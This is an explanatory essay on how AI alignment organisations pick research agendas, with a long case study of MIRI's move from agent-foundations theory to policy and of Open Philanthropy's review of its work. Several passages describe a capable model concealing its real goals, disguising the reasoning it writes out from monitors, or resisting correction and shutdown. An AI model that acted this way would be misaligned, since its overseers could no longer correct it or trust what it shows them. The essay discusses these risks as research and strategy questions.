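# How research organisations choose and divide technical work on AI alignment

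## What organisations choose between, and the criteria they use

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on a large set of tasks, rather than by writing goals into it. A good score shows only that whatever the model has learned to pursue worked on those tasks. *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Neel Nanda's unfinished early overview of the field, compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced humans who want food, status and pleasure and who use birth control. A model could likewise do well in training and pursue something else in use. While the model is weak, its developers can notice this and retrain it. Alignment researchers worry about a model capable enough to conceal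 the difference or resist correction.

Researchers disagree about how an alignment failure would happen, so they do very different work. Nanda's examples ranged from papers on decision theory, the theory of rational choice, to training language models to summarise text. An organisation entering the field has to choose among these problems and decide whether it should do technical research at all.

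### Four kinds of work

Technical alignment researchers look for ways to build, test or understand AI systems so that they do what people intend. Groups usually plan this work as a research agenda, a set of problems and methods they commit to, with a reason to think that progress on them would help. In its 2025 review of the field, the consultancy Arb Research sorted a year of public papers and posts into about 70 agendas, according to its *Methodology* page. Some are tightly organised programmes at one company, while others are informal practices that hundreds of people share without a leader.

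Forecasting involves estimating when AI systems of a given capability will arrive and measuring how fast current ones are improving. Governance is the work of devising rules, standards and agreements under which companies and states develop AI. Some of it is technical, such as working out how inspectors could verify that a country is keeping to a limit on AI development. Outreach explains the risk to the public, politicians and other scientists, and draws new people into the field.

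The four overlap in practice. Nanda listed field-building alongside the technical agendas because technical researchers are often best placed to recruit others, and because good research attracts researchers. But the four compete for the same salary money and senior staff, and a group that is good at one may be poor at another.

### Who does the work

An AI company can study its own models before release with full access to their internals, which outsiders rarely can. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to "black-box" access, in which they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect the computation in between or retrain the model. This makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Companies also have computing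 power and records of how millions of people use their products. But they have a stake in the results. Several experts who took part in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, though the study also stressed the value of industry's data and talent. A company's safety staff also compete with their colleagues for resources. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety, though *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that the figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week.

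Universities train most of the people other organisations hire, and their researchers can pursue questions without a product in mind, but they cannot build the largest systems. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. A university group can still work on theory, small models or more efficient methods. However, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes, it may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its newest system, and independence would matter most for that kind of checking.

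A nonprofit has no product to sell, so it can work on problems that would never earn a company money, and it can criticise companies in public, but it depends on donations. In the United States it also faces a legal limit on lobbying, which is one form of governance work. Under the default rule of the IRS, the US tax authority, a charity may lose its tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation make up a substantial part of its activities. Many charities can instead choose a numerical limit, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets at 20 percent of the first $500,000 spent on the charity's purposes and falling percentages of spending above that, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under this limit, a charity that spends $5 million a year could spend $400,000 of it on lobbying. A company has no such ceiling because it has no exemption to lose. The limits apply only to attempts to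 influence legislation, so they don't restrict a nonprofit's research or forecasting.

Funders, unlike research teams, can back rival agendas at the same time. A team of ten has to choose one or two ideas, while a funder can hold a portfolio in which some projects would be useful under each of several assumptions about the future. However, a funder sees most work through applications, and applicants know what it wants to read. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes the incentive to present ordinary AI progress as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. Private foundations also cannot choose the IRS's sliding scale for lobbying limits, and they pay separate taxes on lobbying.

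Government institutes are part of the state, close to the officials who would have to act on a finding, and they can examine models from competing companies without belonging to any of them. Their position does not guarantee access. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

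### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders and advisers in this field compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much solving the problem would help. Tractability is how far extra effort would advance it. Neglectedness is how little effort it receives now. Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, gives the definitions, which multiply as follows:

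(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources) = good done ÷ extra unit of resources

The unit can be a dollar or a year of one person's work. The middle terms cancel, leaving the quantity a funder wants to know.

In an invented example, solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percent solved. Doubling the effort on it would solve 5 percent of the problem, or 0.05 percent for each 1 percent of extra effort. With 200 people already working on it, one more person would increase the effort by 0.5 percent and add 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of good. With 2,000 people and the other numbers unchanged, one more person would add 0.025 units.

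A planner can estimate such numbers from experience for a vaccine programme, but has much less to go on for research. Each factor is also unreliable for a different reason.

The importance of a research problem depends on how AI systems would fail. Detecting deception matters enormously if dangerous systems will deceive their trainers, but less if the trouble comes from many well-behaved systems interacting badly. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the general point with an example from physics, where nobody can say how many people a breakthrough will eventually affect.

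How neglected alignment looks depends on whom one counts. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff work, "in some sense", on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs before a company sells it. Including them makes alignment look far less neglected than counting only people who worry about systems more capable than humans. A count of current staff also leaves out what others would do next. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a 2026 forum post, argues that companies will fund safety research until another dollar of it earns them no more than another dollar spent on capabilities, so an outsider who does the same commercially useful work adds roughly nothing. The author concludes that donors should prefer policy advocacy, methods for verifying treaties, and ambitious research that no company has a commercial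 reason to pay for. The model is simplified and has no spending data behind it, and the author concedes that it matters who does the work inside a company, since staff who do not care about the long-term danger may settle for hiding symptoms. Even so, a funder could usefully ask any applicant whether a company would have done the same work within a few months anyway.

Tractability is the factor that 80,000 Hours calls typically the hardest to score, because it means predicting what effort will achieve. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, looked at problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they cannot place even to the nearest factor of ten. The essay treats such a problem as having a hidden threshold, an amount of work that solves it, with nothing solved before that point. If the threshold could lie anywhere between x and y,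 with each doubling as likely as any other to contain it, then the chance of success by the time people have spent z is:

log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 10,000 (again invented figures), going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, as judged at the outset. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds the same amount but takes ten times as many extra researcher-years. The three-factor formula works well for this pattern of diminishing returns, which is the reason for preferring neglected problems. That preference can mislead where a field needs a critical mass of people before it makes progress.

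The model is also less sensitive to uncertainty than one might expect. If the upper limit is raised a hundredfold, to a million researcher-years, a doubling still adds 6 points. But the model cannot account for the possibility that the problem has no solution or that the researchers have misdescribed it, and both are real concerns in alignment.

Multiplying the three factors also multiplies their uncertainties. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, so a problem that looks thirty times as promising as another may not be the better choice. Scores also depend on how a problem is defined. A narrow, well-chosen problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so an organisation can raise its own agenda's score by changing what the agenda includes. Some surveys ask experts for the scores, as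 *Expert Survey* (2025) did when it ranked research areas by importance times tractability, but the combined scores are still guesses.

### Comparative advantage

The formula ranks problems for the world as a whole, but an organisation must also decide which of them to take on itself, given what others can do. An invented example shows why it should not simply choose the work it does best, or the work it does better than others.

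Organisation A can produce 10 units of theory in a year, or 6 units of outreach. Organisation B can produce 4 units of either. A is better at both. But for every unit of outreach A gives up 1.67 units of theory, while B gives up only 1. Suppose the field needs 4 units of outreach:

| Who does the outreach | Theory produced | Outreach produced |
|---|---|---|
| B, full time | 10 (all from A) | 4 |
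| A, for two-thirds of the year | 7.33 (3.33 from A, 4 from B) | 4 |

B should do the outreach because it has a comparative advantage there, meaning it would give up less of other valuable work to do it than A would.

The conclusion depends on the field wanting some of both. If a unit of outreach were worth less than 1 unit of theory however much outreach there was, both organisations should do theory; if it were always worth more than 1.67, both should do outreach. Between those values they should split. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* makes the same point about individuals and adds the condition that others must respond. If B insists on doing theory and nobody else will do outreach, A may have to. Outreach has no market price, so the two organisations have to work out its value by talking to each other and to their funders, and they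 may not agree. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to start from the role in which they would achieve most on their own, and to adjust it only as far as they have evidence about everyone else.

### Theory of change, delay and side effects

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a safer outcome. Writing it down makes it easier to see which step is most likely to fail. Arb Research does this for most of the agendas in its review. One agenda has people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to catch bad intentions early. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the answer, and if training does not teach the model to disguise that reasoning.

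*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues against requiring a direct line from each project to a specific disaster. It draws on the study of industrial accidents, where disasters rarely have a single root cause. Much of what prevents them is indirect, such as a company's attitude to safety or the cost of adding a safety feature. Research that lowers that cost may help a great deal without addressing a particular failure. It is still worth asking for a looser account of how the work helps.

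The time until work pays off matters because research that matures after dangerous systems arrive is no use against them. How much a delay matters therefore depends on timelines, the estimates of when such systems will arrive. Short timelines favour methods that companies can apply to their current models. Hendrycks and Mazeika give two arguments for slower work. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The report dates from 1984 and concerned aircraft, and AI companies replace their models far more often than air forces replace planes, so the figure may not apply to AI. Their other argument applies better: in a crisis, people use whatever ideas are already available, so someone has to have developed them beforehand. Nanda made a similar case for recruiting early. If researchers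 will understand the problem properly only in the last few years before dangerous systems arrive, the field will need a large workforce at that point, and training one takes time.

The last criterion is whether the work also speeds up AI capabilities, the general ability of models to perform tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. Their main example is teaching models to satisfy user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so this training also makes models smarter, which can make them safer or more dangerous. Work on truthfulness has the same side effect, because telling the truth partly depends on getting the answer right. They advise safety researchers to work instead on honesty and on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

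Hendrycks and Mazeika also proposed that researchers measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and ordinary performance. They tried this on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers were better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without raising accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count those methods as clear safety progress. *Safetywashing* similarly recommends benchmarks whose scores do not rise merely because models get more capable.

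Some researchers reply that they need highly capable models in order to study the problems such models will pose. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build those models without help from safety researchers. A stronger objection comes from an agenda, listed by Arb Research, that deliberately looks for methods that improve alignment and capabilities together. Developers would adopt such methods without any pressure, and Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves want safety features to be less burdensome. An organisation has reason to accept some acceleration if it thinks companies will ignore anything burdensome, but not if it thinks every extra month counts. It can't be very sure of either view. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has considered which areas of science it would be good to speed up and which would add risk, and describes its ability to predict such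 things as "highly limited".

### Why assessment is hard

Nobody can yet check these judgements against the result they aim at, which is that people keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. That outcome will also happen only once, so reviewers can't compare results with and without a given institute, as a drug trial compares treated and untreated patients. Even a good outcome would leave the credit in doubt, since the problem might have been easier than anyone feared. Reviewers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as published papers, the opinion of other experts, and performance on proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for goals concerning future ones. Steady progress on these measures can still mislead. Cotton-Barratt points out that when researchers break a hard question into parts, almost all of the difficulty may be in one part,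 so that years of success on the others bring the answer only slightly closer.

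## MIRI: from mathematical theory to policy and communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. It has changed its main line of work several times and has usually published its reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in late 2023, recounts this history in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

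From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities. Some members were concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Others, who became known as the rationality community, wanted to get better at reasoning in general. In 2013, MIRI made technical research its main work.

### The case for theory first

MIRI chose to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent would work, meant as a basis for alignment. Around the end of 2015, its *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* defended this choice with an analogy about a civilisation that can fly but has neither calculus nor a theory of gravity, and wants to land people on the Moon. With enough trial and error, its engineers could build a rocket that reaches space, but they could not aim it, because their best tools assume that rockets travel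 in straight lines. A skilled pilot could not make up for the faulty flight plan by correcting course on the way.

A theorist in that civilisation should first work out the angle and speed at which a cannonball must leave a cannon to orbit a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. The real flight won't use a cannon, but anyone who can't solve this simpler problem isn't ready to plan that flight.

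The equivalent question for AI is whether someone with an extremely powerful computer, an internet connection, an automated factory and plenty of money could program the computer to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. This removes the engineering problem, since computing power is no longer scarce, and most of the moral problem, since diamond is easier to specify than human welfare. The remaining problem is how to write a program that stays aimed at a goal. MIRI thought that solving it would complete a large share of alignment research.

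One missing piece was a theory of logical uncertainty. A sensible reasoner who has not calculated the billionth decimal digit of pi would say there is about a one in ten chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. Real computers have limited time, so the theory does not describe them. MIRI's researchers later found a partial answer called logical induction, which MIRI's *Research* page summarises. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probabilities as share prices. The prices count as reasonable if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The researchers gave an algorithm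 that meets this condition.

Another paper on the same page was about corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its makers correct it. The researchers looked for goals that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

MIRI deliberately left work outside alignment theory to others. It considered safety engineering, such as making software transparent or making it fail gracefully, to be inseparable from ordinary AI development. It left what a powerful AI should be used for to moral philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers. It left strategy research, such as forecasting the course of AI development and studying how countries might coordinate, to several new academic centres and AI Impacts, a forecasting group once housed at MIRI. All of these areas seemed to MIRI likely to grow after a year of rising interest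 in AI risk, so it concentrated on alignment theory, which was still short of people.

MIRI also argued that theoretical work was tractable. Smarter-than-human AI might be many decades away and might not resemble any existing software, so it was hard to know in advance what safety engineering to do. Theory was abstract enough to apply to many possible designs and formal enough for researchers to tell when they had made progress.

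The second half of that claim is weaker than it looks, because a proof shows that a theorem is true, not that it matters for controlling an AI system. MIRI conceded that before Newton nobody could easily have known to study gravitation rather than the aether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light. Open Philanthropy also had to consider whether the theorems mattered when it reviewed MIRI's papers. The first half of the claim depended on how AI would develop. Companies built their strongest systems by training large networks rather than by writing down an agent's reasoning, so a theory of ideal reasoning has no obvious place in that process. It may still help people understand what they are building, as MIRI later argued.

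### Research kept private

In 2017, alongside agent foundations, MIRI started a second programme that involved much more programming. It had money to spend because it passed the final target of that year's fundraiser and collected the full $300,000 available to it from a matching challenge (MIRI, 2017). It could also use more people, since good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work, while agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

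Nate Soares, who led the research with Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, described the programme in a 2018 post for MIRI. Its most ambitious part was a search for a replacement for gradient descent, the standard procedure for training modern networks. Soares believed that a highly capable system trained this way would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made today's models much more robust. The team wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but produce systems people could understand. They did not expect it to be as fast or convenient as existing methods, so even if they succeeded completely, someone would still have had to persuade companies to adopt a slower method.

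Soares called the purpose of all this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The post gives the example of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, which confused even the best mathematicians in 1700. It doesn't confuse an undergraduate today, because Georg Cantor and others developed better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought people were similarly confused about words such as "optimisation" and "aiming".

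Around the same time, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

The main reason for not publishing everything was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought alignment insights might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and if alignment insights were like that, MIRI should publish them all. But they might instead be like probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Nobody could tell in advance which kind a given insight would be. The danger is smaller if powerful AI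 is close, since new theory would have little time to influence how it is built. Soares recognised this but was unwilling to adopt a policy that would be safe only in that case.

Another reason was psychological. Researchers said that they avoided whole lines of thought because they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The evidence for this is the researchers' own impressions. Soares also argued that writing papers took time away from research and that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders.

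The post also listed drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism, help other researchers and show donors that its work deserved support, and keeping secrets would itself be a burden. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial and hoped to offset only some of the effect on recruitment.

The policy also made the programme very hard to judge, since outside experts had few papers to review. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Without seeing the results behind this verdict, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were bad, the team had carried them out badly, or someone else should try again.

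MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It continued both research programmes at a smaller scale, helped set up a shared office for other organisations and wrote up its general views, which were bleak. Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021. On April Fool's Day 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

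### The argument for policy

In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research, and it announced the decision in January 2024. MIRI's main objective would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Communications would serve that objective, and alignment research would continue at a lower priority.

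Bourgon's update for MIRI rests on three premises: alignment research is very unlikely to succeed before someone builds a system that could cause human extinction; the public and policymakers are more willing to listen than MIRI expected; and an international halt, though improbable, is now more likely to prevent disaster than any other plan. None of these is enough by itself. A halt would be much less urgent if research were likely to succeed in time, and pursuing one would be pointless if governments would not listen.

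#### Whether alignment research would come too late

MIRI based the first premise on its own lack of success and its opinion that most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the hard part. It also expected little time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what people can do. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate for AGI's arrival was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

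One commenter on the update replied that the problem had hardly been attempted, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original line of attack and that many of them shared the same philosophical background. The commenter compared this to late nineteenth-century physics, when physicists spent decades looking for the aether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped the assumption. The commenter thought that researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years, and wanted more people working in ways unlike MIRI's.

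This is a good objection to the claim that alignment is hopeless. The failure of 20 like-minded people is weak evidence of what a larger and more varied group could do, and doubling such a small group would be cheap. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the answer will come too late. Ten years was slightly longer than the typical MIRI researcher expected to have, and Einstein had decades of experimental results to explain, while alignment researchers can't yet run the experiment they care about most. Someone who replied to the comment agreed with most of it, which suggests the disagreement was more about how to divide people between research and policy than about whether research was worth doing.

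Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, said that it had once been too sure it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and was now too sure that alignment was extremely difficult. Under a later post by MIRI, a critic complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program and had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. These mistakes are a reason to distrust MIRI's confidence but not much of a reason for optimism, since someone who was wrong about how AI would be built could either overestimate or underestimate its dangers.

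The long-standing critic also showed that the case for slowing down does not need MIRI's level of certainty. The critic estimated a 50 percent chance of catastrophe from failed alignment and, if alignment succeeded, a 50 percent chance of losing most of the future's value anyway. Together these give a 75 percent chance of a very bad outcome, which the critic considered more than enough to justify a pause. Whether an organisation should move its staff out of research does depend on how hard alignment is, because that affects what they would have achieved by staying. In the discussion, a defender of MIRI's approach acknowledged that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought someone might solve alignment in time.

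Some critics worried that if alignment then appeared to go well, MIRI would lose its credibility and other people calling for a pause might lose theirs too. MIRI's side answered that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong. MIRI also did not need to convince politicians that a solution was generations away. They could more easily check that the problem was unsolved, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field saw a serious chance of failure. This answer is reasonable for MIRI's own reputation, but it doesn't address the possible damage to everyone else's.

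#### Whether governments would listen

In March 2023 TIME published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

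These events showed that people were interested, but a treaty would require much more than interest. Readers may open an article because it is alarming, and a senator can ask a question without intending to legislate. The release of ChatGPT and warnings by the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also caused much of the change, so it might have continued without MIRI.

Later evidence supports the premise more strongly, at least in what people say. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, as quoted in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly in September and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence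 (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities of every kind). By the autumn MIRI could also point to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions.

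Action has been much slower. At an event in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". MIRI wrote in late 2025 that its conversations with policymakers had improved over the year, and that it was not yet clear how much would come of them.

On LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the rationality community, the user robo (2024) criticised the field from the opposite direction in *robo's Shortform*. robo argued that from 2013 to 2023, people who wanted to stop anyone from building dangerous AI had researched how to build AI, when an ordinary person would have asked the government to ban it, and that they had nothing ready when the public proved fairly receptive. MIRI's timetable partly supports this. It decided on the change in 2023, spent much of 2024 hiring and training, and published a draft treaty only in September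 2025. A small policy team in 2018 would have had few politicians to talk to, but it could have done some of that drafting.

#### Whether a halt was the better bet

Bourgon's update says that policy efforts seem "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knows of seems even less likely to. This compares two small probabilities that nobody can measure, and a modest change to either would reverse the conclusion. MIRI also had a fallback less demanding than a halt, called an "off switch", in which governments would build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects even if they were not yet willing to use them. That work would be useful under a wider range of political conditions than a treaty signed today.

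The value of a halt also depends on how the time is used. Commenters under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time for alignment research would stop paying for it, and one answered that MIRI still sponsored some. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then let the enhanced people solve the problem. Several readers asked why MIRI did not fund that research, and were told that it would probably do better to encourage others. MIRI's plan therefore depends on a scientific programme that MIRI is not running, though the same is true of most groups that work on one part of a larger problem.

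Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, agrees that the field was right to put more effort into a global pause after 2023 but thinks it has since gone too far. Alexander wants a backup plan in case no treaty comes. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasted, perhaps a few months, and spend that time on alignment research with the help of very advanced models. The plan is dangerous, as Alexander says, and it works only if those companies already have good alignment teams. It is therefore an argument for the field to work on both a pause and alignment research, though MIRI doesn't need to do both if somebody else does the research.

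The strongest recent challenge to MIRI's pursuit of an international agreement is that there may not be enough time to reach one. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) estimates that superintelligence may arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic concludes that people without technical skills should work on whatever could produce a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic lists persuading the AI companies directly, lobbying California and, if an incident much worse than those of 2026 occurs, lobbying the federal government, but not an international agreement among major powers. Short timelines were a large part of MIRI's case against research, since theory matures slowly, but treaties are slow too. MIRI can reply that a pause in one state or country would only let others catch up. But if Jurkovic's dates are right, the first steps towards a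 halt would have to be domestic.

### A dissent inside the announcement

Lisa Thiergart, one of the people thanked for helping with Bourgon's update, disagreed in one of its footnotes. Thiergart accepted that MIRI could contribute to policy and communications in the short term, but argued that research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers and use its technical skill to answer questions for regulators, such as how to write safety standards with measurable requirements. Thiergart thought government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies would be more likely to respond to technical evidence than to philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

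In 2018 Soares wrote that outreach already made up most of the work motivated by concern about AGI, and that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research. By the end of 2024 MIRI believed that few scientists were candidly telling policymakers and the public how dangerous the situation was, and that it had a record of getting such ideas across. Both judgements could have been right when they were made, because by then MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their research and thought they were giving up very little by leaving it.

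One reader of the announcement on the EA Forum approved of the new strategy but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could take up such different work. MIRI mostly recruited new people for it. It also set up a technical governance team, which studies how governments could monitor and enforce limits on AI. This is close to what Thiergart had asked for, although he wanted research to remain central to MIRI's work and was less hopeful about an early political breakthrough.

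### Staff, money and output since 2024

The new strategy redirected MIRI without making it much larger. Its yearly spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, with the peak in 2020, when the team was largest, and the low point in 2022. It projected $5.6 million for 2024. In December 2025 MIRI (2025) expected to finish the year at about $7.1 million and gave a median forecast of $8 million for 2026, divided as follows:

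| Part of the 2026 budget | Forecast | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million | communications, including $1.2 million for programmes |
| Operations | $2.6 million | administration and general running costs |
| Research | $2.3 million | mostly governance research |

The communications team then had about seven full-time members, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. Alignment research continued on a small scale.

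MIRI had wondered whether donors who had paid for mathematics would also pay for advocacy. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors, and said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched this with $1.6 million. The total was a little over half the target and left MIRI short of the two years of reserves it tries to keep. MIRI reported further generous donations in the first half of 2026. During the campaign, one potential donor asked which of its past projects had been "home runs", and how it could tell. Any communications group would find this hard to answer, and MIRI's years of unpublished research made it harder.

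The most visible product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. By MIRI's account, journalists were often sharply divided about it. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, as MIRI had expected. According to MIRI, members of Congress said in private conversations that the book had affected their thinking.

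The technical governance team's work is easier to examine because the team publishes it. One paper argues that tests can establish the minimum level of an AI model's ability but not the maximum, so regulators should not make tests their main protection. Another compares four ways governments might respond to AI and finds that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That conclusion matches MIRI's existing position, so the assumptions behind it deserve close scrutiny.

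In November 2025 the team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The treaty is meant to stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while leaving people free to use current systems that are safe. The draft gives critics specific terms to attack and officials a starting point, though it cannot make governments willing to sign. Members of the team also joined the working groups for the European Union's code of practice and presented six papers at a workshop in 2026. That summer MIRI ran a fellowship to find and train more researchers of this kind.

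As of late 2026, MIRI describes its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and calls alignment research "a fairly small part" of its activities. It also runs a daily news channel, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs, privacy and other AI issues. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those topics will listen to its views on extinction.

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, donotaccept.ai, and planned to show a video in cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, supported the idea of a campaign but doubted that this one would persuade anybody new. rcc wrote that neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the video appealed to viewers' fear of extinction without explaining why AI would cause it. Another commenter thought the advert was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. Testing the advert on people who had never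 heard of MIRI could settle much of this disagreement. In its plans for 2026, MIRI had said that it still needed to hire staff, including someone to measure which arguments work.

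## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, which was then spending about $2 million a year, mostly on agent foundations. The work did not fit neatly into any academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Open Philanthropy found it "especially difficult to evaluate", reviewed it at length, and published its reasoning and many of the reviews.

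### How the review worked

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to show what one more researcher might add. This also kept out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Because of these limits, the five were not necessarily MIRI's best work overall. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) expected a paper that was not reviewed to impress readers more than two of the five would.

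Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a digit of pi that hasn't been calculated. The other was about systems that reason about themselves. A program might be allowed to replace its own code only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version would have to check its successor in the same way, and so on. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent logical system powerful enough for this kind of reasoning can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply trust every proof made with its own rules. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built logical machinery for a chain of any chosen length, but not a program that updates itself. Longer chains need stronger mathematical assumptions.

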